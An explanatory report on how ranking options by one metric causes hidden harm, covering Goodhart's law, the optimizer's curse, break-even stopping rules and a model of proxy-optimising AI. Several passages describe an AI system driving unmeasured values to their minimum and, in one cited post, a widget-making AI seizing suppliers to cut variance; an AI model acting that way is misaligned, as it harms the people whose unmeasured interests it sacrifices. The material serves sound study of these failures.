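# Hidden side effects of choosing options from a ranked list by a single metric

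## The metric, the list and what the metric leaves out

People choosing among many possible actions often estimate how each would affect one measured quantity, rank the actions by that estimate and start at the top. Governments use this procedure to set budgets, companies use it to decide on product changes, and engineers build it into software. It takes little effort, is easy to defend and usually works at first. But an action can raise the measured quantity while doing harm that nobody measures, and the ranking doesn't show that harm.

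The everyday case is a university department from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on when maximising a simplified measure does harm. The department judges its research by the number of papers it publishes and sets out to maximise that number. Suppose the head lists what the staff could do next year: write up some finished studies that were set aside, cut a long paper into three short ones, or send slight variations of an old paper to several journals. Each of these is an *option*, meaning one action, plan, answer or policy that the chooser can take from the list. The number of papers is the *tracked metric*, the single measured quantity by which the head ranks the options. An option's gain on the metric, written m, is the number of papers it adds.

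Options also have effects that the metric leaves out. Cutting up the long paper takes more of its readers' time and makes the finding harder to follow, and the variations use up referees' patience. An option's *hidden effect*, written h, is its effect on everything that matters but that nobody measures. It has the same units as m and is negative when the effect is harmful. Lost originality, for example, can be expressed as the number of papers the department would give up to avoid it. If an option adds two papers but does harm that the department would give up half a paper to avoid, then m is 2, h is −0.5, and the option's *true value*, m + h, is 1.5. The head would rank by true value if anyone could measure it. Hidden effects can also be good, since writing up an old study may teach a doctoral student how to write.

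*Greedy selection* means taking the option with the largest gain on the tracked metric, then the one with the next largest, and so on. The *marginal option* is the option that comes next.

The paper count is also an example of a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for true value. Neth's other examples are test scores for education, step counts for health and gross domestic product for welfare. He does not think people should simply give up proxies, because they make decisions possible when true value is too complicated to measure. He distinguishes proxies that measure part of what matters from those that measure none of it but that people believe rise and fall with it. The worry with a partial proxy is what happens to the part it omits, while the worry with a merely correlated one is whether the correlation will hold when the proxy is heavily used.

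### Taking the top option, or working down the list

Choosing one option from a ranked list goes wrong in different ways from choosing many. Someone hiring one person, or picking one charity for a donation, needs only the top of the list, while the head of department has a year of staff time to fill and will take many options.

The top option's score can be high partly by luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a chooser who takes the highest estimate at face value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased, because picking the highest one favours options that happen to be overestimated. In their example, which the reference entry *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the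 three estimates then averages 0.85. In the terms used above, h averages zero across the three options and −0.85 for the option that the chooser picks.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand, and do so more strongly when the evidence is weaker. When all the estimates are about equally reliable, this lowers the forecast but doesn't change the choice, because the top option still has the highest adjusted estimate. The choice itself can be wrong when reliability varies a great deal between options, a condition that a comment in *The optimizer’s curse and wrong-way reductions* takes from a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu. Unreliable estimates are concentrated at both ends of a ranking, so if the chooser looks through enough candidates, the highest estimate will probably belong to one that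 is hard to judge, even if hard-to-judge candidates are worth slightly less on average.

Working down the list can go wrong even if every figure for m is exactly right. The department's first options are the finished studies, which add many papers for little trouble. Further down are options that add one paper, or an even chance of one. The hidden damage may not shrink with the gain, because a thin paper takes up a referee's afternoon whether it came from the top of the list or the bottom. After the break-even point, each option adds less on the metric than the harm it does elsewhere, and so makes the overall result worse. The paper count still rises with each option, so a head who watches only the count has no reason to stop.

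For someone who takes only the top option, the risk comes from the highest score. For someone working down the list, it comes from a long run of options with modest gains, since large gains are more likely to outweigh the hidden harm. The remedies are not interchangeable, because marking down a suspiciously high score does not tell the department when to stop, and stopping early does not help a donor whose single choice was a fluke.

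### Goodhart's law

Most writing on these problems mentions *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with what it measured once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart formulated it while he was an adviser at the Bank of England, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*. His encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes its origin. In the early 1970s central banks adopted money supply targets as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the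 banks had chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and says he based it on limited observation without deeper analysis. Most people now quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, credit that wording to Marilyn Strathern, who was following Keith Hoskin. It comes from Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an anthropologist's account of how auditing had spread through British universities, a setting close to that of the department with its paper count.

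Both versions concern the link between a measure and the thing it measured, and neither implies that the thing itself gets worse. A metric used as a target can become much less accurate and still have done good on balance, so evidence that it has become unreliable is not enough to show harm.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's remark also doesn't explain how the collapse happens. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) defined them more carefully in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Garrabrant's running example is height as a proxy for basketball skill.

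The *regressional* mechanism causes the optimiser's curse. Choosing for a high proxy also chooses for whatever makes the proxy differ from the goal. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6′3″. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact metric has this effect. Garrabrant also rates it the most benign of the four mechanisms, because a chooser who faces only this one should still take the highest score.

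In the *extremal* mechanism, very high values of the proxy occur only in unusual conditions, where the familiar relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives an abstract case in which more searching can undo its earlier gains. Each point in a cloud has a proxy value and a goal value that tend to rise together, and only points inside a large circle around the average are possible. Someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy. With a few draws, or a few hundred, the kept point's goal value improves too. With an enormous number of draws, the kept point ends up at the edge of the circle where the proxy is highest, and its goal value is back to average because the limit on possible points, rather than the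 correlation, now determines the outcome.

The *causal* mechanism occurs when the chooser changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller makes this mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant extend the idea to actions that change the relationship itself. A planner may use an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind and make the model wrong there. This is relevant to working down a list, because the model would still be accurate after the first windmill but may be wrong by the fiftieth.

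*Adversarial* failure occurs when other people learn which proxy the chooser uses and, for their own ends, arrange to score well on it, as when a hopeful player lies about his height. Hood and Piotrowska retell the classic example, a perhaps apocryphal Soviet cartoon in which a nail factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. Goodhart himself later worked on a modern form of the problem. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who pay to alter the data a prediction algorithm receives about them.

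Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failure, without an opponent or any change in anyone's behaviour. Causal failure needs no opponent either, but it does require the chooser to intervene in the world rather than just pick from existing options. The best-known stories, including the nail factory, are about people gaming a target, and Garrabrant thinks this adversarial failure is also the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation. Honest staff, or a list of options that cannot react, would remove only this one of the four mechanisms, though a reader who knows only those stories might conclude that either would make a metric safe.

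Selection can also go too far down a list in a way that fits none of the four very well. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, caused by optimisation. If every option on the department's list did the same amount of hidden harm, ranking by papers would give the same order as ranking by true value, and no relationship would collapse. Greedy selection would still go on to choose options that do more harm than good. The broader word *overoptimisation*, which means pushing a proxy past the point where true value begins to fall, covers this case too.

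### Why the omitted things tend to suffer

A chooser who ignores something may still change it for the worse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, gave a reason to expect this in a reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay on the website Edge. Neth quotes the passage. Russell wrote that when a system optimises a function of many variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

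The usual reason is that measured and unmeasured things draw on the same limited resources. In the department, that resource is time. An hour spent checking a result or talking with a student could go into another paper, and a head who counts only papers has no reason not to move it. At first the extra hours may come from meetings that nobody will miss, and research improves. After that they come from checking and teaching. The count rises in both cases, so the process tends to continue until there are no such hours left to move. Neth builds on a theorem to this effect about *unmentioned attributes*, the valued features of the world that a proxy does not include.

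Russell's "often" is a fair qualification, because some unmeasured things help to produce the measured one. A department that needs laboratory equipment to publish will maintain it, at least as far as publishing requires. The side effects also depend on how hard the chooser pushes the metric. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that Russell's claim is not obviously true of a modest goal. An AI system told to make as many widgets as possible gains from controlling more of the world, whereas one told to make fifteen could apparently just make them.

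The post then answers its own objection by pointing out that output varies by chance. A system that scores best when production is exactly fifteen therefore gains from reducing that variation, and it might build spare capacity or take over its suppliers to do so. It still pushes one variable to an extreme, by making random variation as small as possible. This reply applies only to a chooser that has the power to take such control and no other reason to hold back. A head of department lacks that power and has other reasons to hold back, and a target of fifteen papers, instead of as many as possible, would remove most of the reason for sending out variations of an old paper.

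## A list of ten options, worked through

Suppose a firm runs a website for booking holidays and tracks the number of bookings a day. Its staff have thought of ten changes to the site, and they know exactly how many daily bookings each would add: 100, 60, 35, 20, 12, 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Each change would also clutter the pages a little and give the support team one more thing to explain. Nobody measures these side effects, but the firm would give up 5 bookings a day to avoid them for any one change, so h is −5 for every option. No change alters the effect of another.

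The staff work down the list by greedy selection, with these results:

| Option | Gain on the metric (m) | Metric total | True value of this option (m − 5) | Total true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 60 | 160 | 55 | 150 |
| 3 | 35 | 195 | 30 | 180 |
| 4 | 20 | 215 | 15 | 195 |
| 5 | 12 | 227 | 7 | 202 |
| 6 | 7 | 234 | 2 | 204 |
| 7 | 4 | 238 | −1 | 203 |
| 8 | 2 | 240 | −3 | 200 |
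| 9 | 1 | 241 | −4 | 196 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 241.5 | −4.5 | 191.5 |

The metric rises at every step and ends at 241.5. True value peaks at 204 after the sixth change and then falls to 191.5, because the last four changes together add only 7.5 bookings but do hidden harm worth 20.

The firm is still much better off than when it started. Continuing past the peak has lowered true value by about 6%, and a longer list would lower it further. If the gains kept halving after the tenth change, the metric would never pass 242, while true value would keep falling by nearly 5 with each change. The 49th change would leave the firm worse off than if it had never changed the site.

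Gains can be even more concentrated in real lists than in this one. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. The top 2% of ideas brought 74.8% of the gains, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing*. In the invented list, the top two changes out of ten bring about two thirds. A firm with a list like Bing's could skip most of the changes and lose little on the metric.

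### Where to stop

After k changes, the firm's true value is the sum of the first k gains minus 5k. Another change with gain m alters that total by m − 5, so it is worth making only if m is above 5. The gains get smaller down the list, so once one change falls short, all the later ones do too. In general, the chooser should stop at the break-even point, where the next option's gain equals its expected hidden cost. Here that point lies between the sixth change, with a gain of 7, and the seventh, with a gain of 4. Continuing until the gain reaches zero would be right only if the hidden cost were zero.

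The firm does not need to know the hidden cost precisely. If the staff guessed 10 instead of 5, they would stop after the fifth change with a true value of 202. If they guessed 2.5, they would stop after the seventh with 203. Either mistake loses 1 or 2, because options near the break-even point add or subtract little value. Ignoring the hidden cost altogether would lose 12.5.

When the cost is known, this is ordinary business advice. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) say that a firm running A/B tests should estimate each idea's gain with Bayes' rule, which allows for noise in the test, and implement the idea if the estimated gain exceeds the cost of implementing it. The decision is harder when the firm knows only the average cost of changes and can't see the cost of any particular one.

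Li, Luo and Zhang (2024) worked out that case in *Seesaw Experimentation*. In their model, a firm cares about two dimensions of performance, say revenue and user satisfaction. In each period it prioritizes one, tests a new idea on that dimension alone, and adopts the idea if the result is positive. This report calls the idea's effect on the other dimension h. The two effects are normally distributed with the same negative mean μ and the same standard deviation σ, and they may be correlated. The firm's overall performance can decline in the long run even though every change it adopted passed its test.

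With no correlation, the firm declines if the average harm is more than about 0.61 standard deviations. Below that, the adopted changes gain enough on the tested dimension to offset the average damage to the other. A positive correlation makes decline less likely and a negative one makes it more likely, but the firm can decline even when the correlation is positive. If the average harm is one standard deviation, for example, it declines at any correlation below about 0.31.

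The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is a hurdle, a minimum gain that a change must show before the firm adopts it. If ρ is the correlation, a change with gain u has an expected hidden cost of (1 − ρ)|μ| − ρu. Setting that equal to u gives the best hurdle:

z* = |μ| × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With no correlation, the hurdle is the average harm, as in the table. If the average harm is 5, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the hurdle to 1.7, because a change that helps one dimension probably helps the other too. A correlation of −0.5 raises it to 15, and the booking firm would stop after its fourth change. In the model, a small positive hurdle is always better than no hurdle, because the changes it excludes would have added almost nothing to the metric and, on average, done real harm elsewhere.

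That result depends on the average effects being negative, and in the basic model the typical idea harms even the dimension it was meant to improve. But according to Dmitriev (2016), about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested helped the metric, a third made no difference and a third hurt it, which fits an average near zero. Li and colleagues note that decline can still happen when only one of the two averages is negative, as long as their sum is below zero. The average hidden effect is therefore the important quantity, and past results on the metric don't measure it.

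A break-even point can also exist when the gains stay constant. A reader's comment on *All I know is Goodhart*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives an example. True value is x + 2y, but the chooser tracks only x. At the start x is 2 and y is 10, so true value is 22. Raising x to 10 brings true value to 30. This uses up the pool of 20 units that x and y share, so each further unit of x takes away a unit of y, which adds 1 to true value and subtracts 2. When x reaches 20, true value is 20, lower than at the start. Each unit of x added 1 to the metric throughout, while the hidden loss per unit jumped from 0 to 2. The commenter adds that knowing the general form of the problem would not tell the chooser when to stop. If the pool had been empty from the beginning, the chooser should never have started, and if it had no limit, there would be no reason to stop.

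### When it is right to take everything

Now suppose the hidden effects average zero and are unrelated to the gains. Each change to the booking site is as likely to make the pages clearer, which adds 5 bookings, as to clutter them, which loses 5. The expected true value after any number of changes then equals the metric total. It keeps rising through all ten changes, to 241.5, so stopping after the sixth would give up 7.5 expected bookings with no offsetting benefit.

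Only the spread of outcomes grows. If the hidden effects are independent, the standard deviation of true value rises from 12.2 after six changes to 15.8 after ten. The last four changes together have a 5 in 16 chance of doing net harm. A firm that cares only about the average should still make them, but one that could not survive a bad result might not. If all the hidden effects had one cause, such as a new page layout that customers turn out to either love or hate, the standard deviation after ten changes would be 50, though the average would be the same.

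*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) develops this case for carrying on further. It imagines a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay where it is. Its designers want it to spend time on either the left-hand square or the right-hand one, and the robot cannot find out which. It gives the left-hand square a probability of 50.1%. Its best policy is to go left and stay there, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points, because moving back and forth would waste turns in the middle. Someone who wanted the right-hand square, but did not yet know which square the robot would consider likelier, would also have told it to pick the likelier one and stay there.

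Armstrong concludes that people need not be too afraid of maximising under uncertainty if four conditions hold. First, the chooser must weigh every candidate account of what is valuable by its probability, rather than maximise only the likeliest one. Second, the correct account must be among the candidates, and the chooser must not have marked it down for being complicated. Third, all the accounts must be on a common scale, so that one with easily inflated numbers cannot dominate. Fourth, if each additional unit of a good thing is worth less than the last, the account of value must include this. He considers the second condition the hardest to secure.

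The last condition changes the robot's behaviour. If each further turn on a square is worth even slightly less than the one before, the best policy is to keep returning to both squares, however unequal the probabilities. Armstrong thinks much of the fear of Goodhart effects arises because people know that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than a world with both, but analyse the problem with measures that just add the two together.

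If some conditions fail, the damage depends on how far the different goals conflict. Armstrong adds squares worth 0.7 under one possible goal and 0.5 under the other. The robot's best policy is to stay on one of those squares, which earns some reward under either goal. In another version, the extra squares are worth 1.5 under one goal and −0.1 under the other, and the robot's best choice scores worse on the less likely goal than doing nothing would.

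The booking firm that looks only at bookings fails the first two conditions, because it considers a single account of value and that account leaves out clutter. It avoids harm only if the clutter averages out. Rohin Shah points out in a comment on the post that the argument applies only when the chooser cannot learn more about what is valuable. A firm that can ask its customers about clutter can do better by asking them than by betting on the likelier answer.

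### What it takes to expect harm

In another post, *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong asks what people must already believe if they expect a proxy to go wrong. He separates the claim that maximising a proxy achieves less true value than maximising true value directly, which is true by definition, from the claim that true value will eventually fall as the chooser raises the proxy further. To show that the second claim can be false, he constructs a mirror image of any true value that falls in this way. The mirror image is twice the proxy minus that true value, and it rises more than twice as fast as the proxy.

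If the proxy is m and true value is m + h, the mirror image is m − h, which reverses the sign of every hidden effect. The booking firm's ten changes would then each bring an unmeasured benefit of 5, and true value would end at 291.5. Armstrong also gives a less artificial example, in which someone who cares about total welfare but uses the welfare of the worst-off as a proxy may do better than the proxy suggests. Anyone who expects harm from a metric is therefore relying on some knowledge about h beyond the fact that it is unmeasured.

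Several readers objected. One wrote that if gross domestic product (GDP) is the proxy for human flourishing, the mirror image of flourishing is twice GDP minus flourishing, which is more complicated than flourishing itself and not something anybody wants. Another tried to repair the general law with what is in effect the extremal mechanism, arguing that strong optimisation leads to unfamiliar conditions, so true value drifts back to its average by default. This is a good reason to expect early gains to disappear, but a weaker reason to expect a result worse than the starting point, unless the starting point was already better than average.

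*All I know is Goodhart* considers how much a chooser could do knowing only that maximising the proxy ends badly. If every pattern of hidden effects is as likely as its mirror image, the effects cancel on average and the chooser should maximise the proxy. But suppose the booking firm learns that making all ten changes would leave it worse off than making none. The hidden effects must then subtract more than 241.5 in total. If they are equal, each subtracts more than 24.15, and the firm should stop after the third change at the latest, since the fourth adds only 20.

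That calculation relies mostly on the assumption that each change does equal harm. Without it, all the harm could come from the first change, and the firm would be right to make the other nine. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* similarly objected that learning one policy is bad reveals little about others unless the chooser knows something about the structure of the hidden effects. Armstrong agreed that one bit of information doesn't help much.

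### Why leftovers tend to be bad

We can learn about h partly from the history of the list. The booking firm's staff are probably not the first to look for improvements. Suppose that earlier staff could judge true value and made every change that would raise it. Any remaining change that raises the metric must then lower true value or leave it the same.

The size of the loss is easy to work out in a simple case. Let m and h be independent, with every value between −10 and 10 equally likely. Among fresh options with a gain of m, the hidden effect averages zero, so the average true value is m. The earlier staff took all those with h above −m. In the leftovers h lies between −10 and −m, so it averages −(10 + m)/2. Adding m gives the average true value of a leftover:

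m − (10 + m)/2 = −(10 − m)/2

A leftover that raises the metric by 9 lowers true value by 0.5 on average, and one that raises the metric by 1 lowers true value by 4.5. Small gains are also much more common among the leftovers, because the earlier staff rejected 45% of the options with a gain of 1 and only 5% of those with a gain of 9. Over all the leftovers that raise the metric, the average gain is 3.3 and the average change in true value is −3.3. Leftovers lower true value on average at every size of gain, so the best choice is to take none of them.

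So hidden effects can average zero when people first draw up a list and be strongly negative by the time someone new looks at it. The remaining options haven't changed, but somebody has already removed the good ones.

Earlier choosers are rarely so thorough, and the result depends heavily on how much they missed. If they overlooked half of the good options at random, a leftover is worth taking on average when its gain is above 1.7. If they overlooked a tenth, the threshold is 5.2, and if they overlooked a hundredth, it is 8.2. A chooser can use the same rule as before, with a threshold that rises the more thoroughly others have already searched.

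### Changes to an optimised thing

A similar argument applies to the side effects of a single change. If something is already as good as it can be, any change makes it worse, and if it is close to that point, most changes do. So when someone alters a thing that has already been optimised, the unplanned effects will tend to make it worse, even if the planned ones are good.

Suppose a machine has eleven settings, and each one reduces the machine's value by the square of its distance from its best position. Ten settings are right, and one is off by 10. An engineer moves that one a unit in the right direction and accidentally shifts each of the others by one unit. The correction gains 19 (100 minus 81) and the accidental shifts lose 10, so the machine improves. If the setting had been off by only 3, the same correction would have gained 5 and the machine would have got worse. Even a perfect correction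 would have gained only 9, which is less than the 10 lost.

On a hill of this shape, the average loss from accidents stays the same as the machine gets better. If one of the other settings were off by 10, an accidental shift of one unit would gain 19 or lose 21, depending on its direction, so the average loss would still be 1. But optimisation uses up the large planned gains that could have outweighed this loss. The booking firm's table has the same pattern, with a constant hidden loss and a shrinking gain.

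Both this argument and the one about leftovers assume that somebody optimised the thing for what the present chooser values. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, test that assumption for the human body, which evolution has long been adjusting. For any proposed enhancement, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden downside. They describe three kinds of good answer.

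Conditions may have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. A treatment that increased both mental energy and calorie use could have been harmful then and welcome now. Not every treatment that sounds similar passes the test. Stimulants reduce the need for sleep, but sleep does more than save energy, so plentiful food does not show that people can safely sleep less.

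The earlier process may also have optimised for something different. Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, and people want other things too. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. Their remaining answer is that people have tools and materials that evolution lacked, but they advise caution with it because evolution has often produced with primitive means what engineers still cannot.

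The same questions apply to the booking site. Earlier staff may have designed it for slow connections, or to sell advertising, or before anyone could translate the pages cheaply. In each case they will have left good options unused. If their aim was unrelated to m and h, the remaining options are as good as a fresh list.

More awkwardly, the earlier staff may have followed the metric itself. In the example with values from −10 to 10, if they made every change that increased bookings, including the harmful ones, none of the remaining changes would increase bookings, but a quarter of them would improve true value. Those improvements would all lower bookings, so a firm that still ranks by bookings would put them at the bottom of its list or leave them off.

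### Options that overlap

So far, the amount each option adds has not depended on what else the firm has done. Azevedo and colleagues also make this assumption, and observe that it fits the industry's habit of running many tests in parallel. But two changes may win over the same customers. Suppose one change brings in 60 people, 30 of them families and 30 couples. A second brings in 50 families, including those 30, and a third brings in 50 couples, including the other 30. A firm that has time for two changes and picks greedily takes the first, which brings in 60, and then either of the others, which adds 20, for a total of 80. The second and third together would have brought in 100.

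Mathematicians call gains of this kind *submodular*, meaning that an option never adds more to a collection after the collection has grown. The gains are also *monotone* if adding an option never lowers the total. When gains on the metric have both properties and the total starts from zero, greedy selection of k options achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best total possible with k options. This guarantee is 75% for two options and falls towards 63% as k grows. *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) credits the result to Nemhauser and colleagues in 1978.

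The proof starts from the fact that, at any stage, adding all k options of the best collection would at least close the gap between the current total and the best possible total. At least one of those options must therefore close 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, so after k steps at most about 37% of the original gap remains.

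This guarantee applies only to the metric, not to true value. The proof assumes that adding what the firm already has to the best collection never lowers the total, which is false when options do harm. The options in the table don't overlap, so greedy selection achieves 100% of the best possible metric total at every step. If each change had a hidden cost of 25, the metric column would be the same, but true value would peak at 120 after three changes and end at −8.5.

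Harshaw and colleagues study benefits minus costs and describe how one bad choice can make plain greedy selection fail, even when the costs are known. Suppose each customer reached is worth 1. A large campaign reaches 100 customers and costs 90, while ten small ones each reach a different ten of those customers and cost 1. The large campaign has the highest net gain, 10 against 9, so the greedy firm runs it first. The small campaigns would then reach no new customers, so the firm stops with a net gain of 10, whereas running only the ten small campaigns would have earned 90.

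Their solution is to count benefits at less than full value in the early steps and raise the weight gradually. With ten steps, the first weight is about 0.39. The firm then rejects the large campaign, which scores 39 − 90, and accepts a small one, which scores 3.9 − 1. In this example the method finds all ten. In general it guarantees a net benefit of at least 63% of the best collection's benefit minus that collection's full cost. Chen and Kuhnle (2026) point out in *Curvature Beyond Positivity* that this guarantee becomes uninformative once the cost exceeds about 63% of the benefit.

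Chen and Kuhnle offer a guarantee that still holds when costs are larger. Their method selects greedily by net value and, after each addition, removes any earlier choice whose contribution to the rest is no longer positive. The guaranteed share of the best result depends on *curvature*, which here measures how badly the options already chosen can interfere with the best collection. The guarantee is the familiar 63% at a curvature of 1 and 43% at 2. In the campaign example the curvature is 10, so the guarantee is only 10%, and the method achieves 11%.

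The pruning step would also have helped the booking firm, but only if somebody could calculate the true value of any set of changes. All ten changes increase bookings, so the firm would have nothing to remove if it judged them by bookings alone.

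## A content feed with limited attention

The booking firm's staff had a written list with a figure for every option. An automated system that makes small adjustments one after another has no such list, but it can go too far in the same way. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains how, using a mathematical model in which a designer wants an AI system to improve the world but can tell it about only some of the things that matter. The theorem on unmentioned attributes that Neth builds on also comes from this model.

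The example is a system that decides which posts and videos people see in a feed. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement (whether people have meaningful interactions), the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each attribute is a number, and the true value of the feed is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. In the model, their squares can add up to at most 100. Because of the squaring, each further unit of an attribute uses up more of the 100 than the one before. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3, and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

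Revenue is easy to measure. Engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers settle for a proxy that is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, leaving out diversity and well-being. The system then changes the feed step by step to raise the proxy as far as the budget allows.

Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. The best possible feed has all four attributes at 5, which uses the whole budget (4 × 25) and gives a true value of 20. The system instead maximizes revenue and engagement quality by using the whole budget on those two. This brings each to 7.07 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a true value of 14.14.

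Whether people lose by this depends on where the feed started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a feed that first shows posts in chronological or random order, so diversity and well-being are high. Suppose revenue and engagement quality are both 1, and diversity and well-being are both 7, which again uses the whole budget and gives a true value of 16. The system raises the proxy from 2 to 14.14 but ultimately lowers true value by 1.86. In the paper's own calculation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It ends below the starting point whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

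### The list inside the feed

The model contains a ranked list, although nobody wrote one. Take revenue and diversity alone, and write s_A for revenue and s_C for diversity. A small cut in diversity frees 2 × s_C units of budget for each unit cut, because that is the slope of the square. A small rise in revenue uses 2 × s_A units of budget for each unit gained. If the system spends everything it frees, each unit of diversity it gives up buys this much revenue:

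s_C / s_A

At the start the rate is 7, so the system gains seven units of revenue for each unit of diversity it gives up. When both attributes are at 5, the rate is 1. When diversity is close to zero, cutting it further adds almost no revenue.

Each trade is an option as defined earlier, with the revenue gained as m and the diversity lost as h. The table divides the process into seven trades that each give up one unit of diversity, so h is always −1. The first trade adds 2.74 units of revenue rather than 7 because the rate has fallen to 1.6 by the end of the trade. The last column shows the true value of the whole feed if the system exchanges well-being for engagement quality at the same pace.

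| Trade | Diversity left | Revenue | Revenue gained (m) | True value of the trade (m − 1) | True value of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 1.00 | | | 16.00 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 1.74 | 19.48 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.00 | 1.26 | 0.26 | 20.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.83 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 19.66 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.40 | 0.57 | −0.43 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.78 | 0.38 | −0.62 | 17.56 |
| 6 | 1 | 7.00 | 0.22 | −0.78 | 16.00 |
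| 7 | 0 | 7.07 | 0.07 | −0.93 | 14.14 |

As on the booking site, the gains shrink while the hidden loss stays the same, and true value peaks at the break-even point. The seventh trade gives up one unit of diversity for 0.07 units of revenue. The system still makes this trade because the proxy includes revenue but not diversity.

The booking firm's staff had to rank their changes to get the best ones first. In the feed, the good trades come early without any ranking, because each further unit of revenue uses more of the budget and each further unit cut from diversity frees less. This order depends on the budget limiting the sum of the four attributes' squares. If it instead limited the sum of the attributes themselves to 16, every trade would be one for one and true value would stay at 16 throughout.

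### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

The general model can have any number of attributes, each with its own lower limit. True value is continuous and rises with every attribute. The resources required for a state of the world also rise continuously with every attribute, and the system can reach only states within the resource limit. The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

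Under Theorem 1, if a system's changes converge to a final state with the highest possible proxy value, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lower limit.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an unmentioned attribute, say diversity, were still above its lower limit in the final state. The system could reduce diversity slightly. This would leave the proxy unchanged, since the proxy doesn't include diversity, and lower the cost, since cost rises with every attribute. Because cost is continuous, the system could then increase revenue slightly and still keep the cost within its limit. That would raise the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as high as possible.

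The argument holds however bad the trade is, as long as revenue rises at all, and a gain of 0.07 is enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad, since an unmentioned attribute might matter very little.

The proof also doesn't use the assumption that true value rises with the attributes in the proxy, so, as Neth points out, it covers proxies that are merely correlated with what people want. Suppose only x has value, and people track y because the two have usually risen together. If x and y share a budget, maximising y still drives x to its minimum. This is one explanation of why a correlation can disappear once people base their choices on it.

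### How bad the final state can be

Neth illustrates the next step with a smaller world that has two attributes, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If neither attribute can fall below zero, the best state has both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25.

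If y can fall below zero, to a limit of −5, the system ends with x at 4.32 and a true value of −0.68. If the limit is −100, x is still 4.32, but the true value is −95.68. The budget keeps x below 4.33 because 2^x can't exceed 20. The system therefore lowers beauty as far as the limit allows, for at most 0.08 more happiness than it had with y at zero.

Theorem 2 identifies when this can happen. For every level of true value, however low, the set of states that fit the budget and are at least that good, ignoring the lower limits, must be *compact*. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either over budget or worse than that level. If this condition holds, optimizing any proxy of the kind described pushes true value below any given level, provided that the lower limit of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so compactness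 at every level is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

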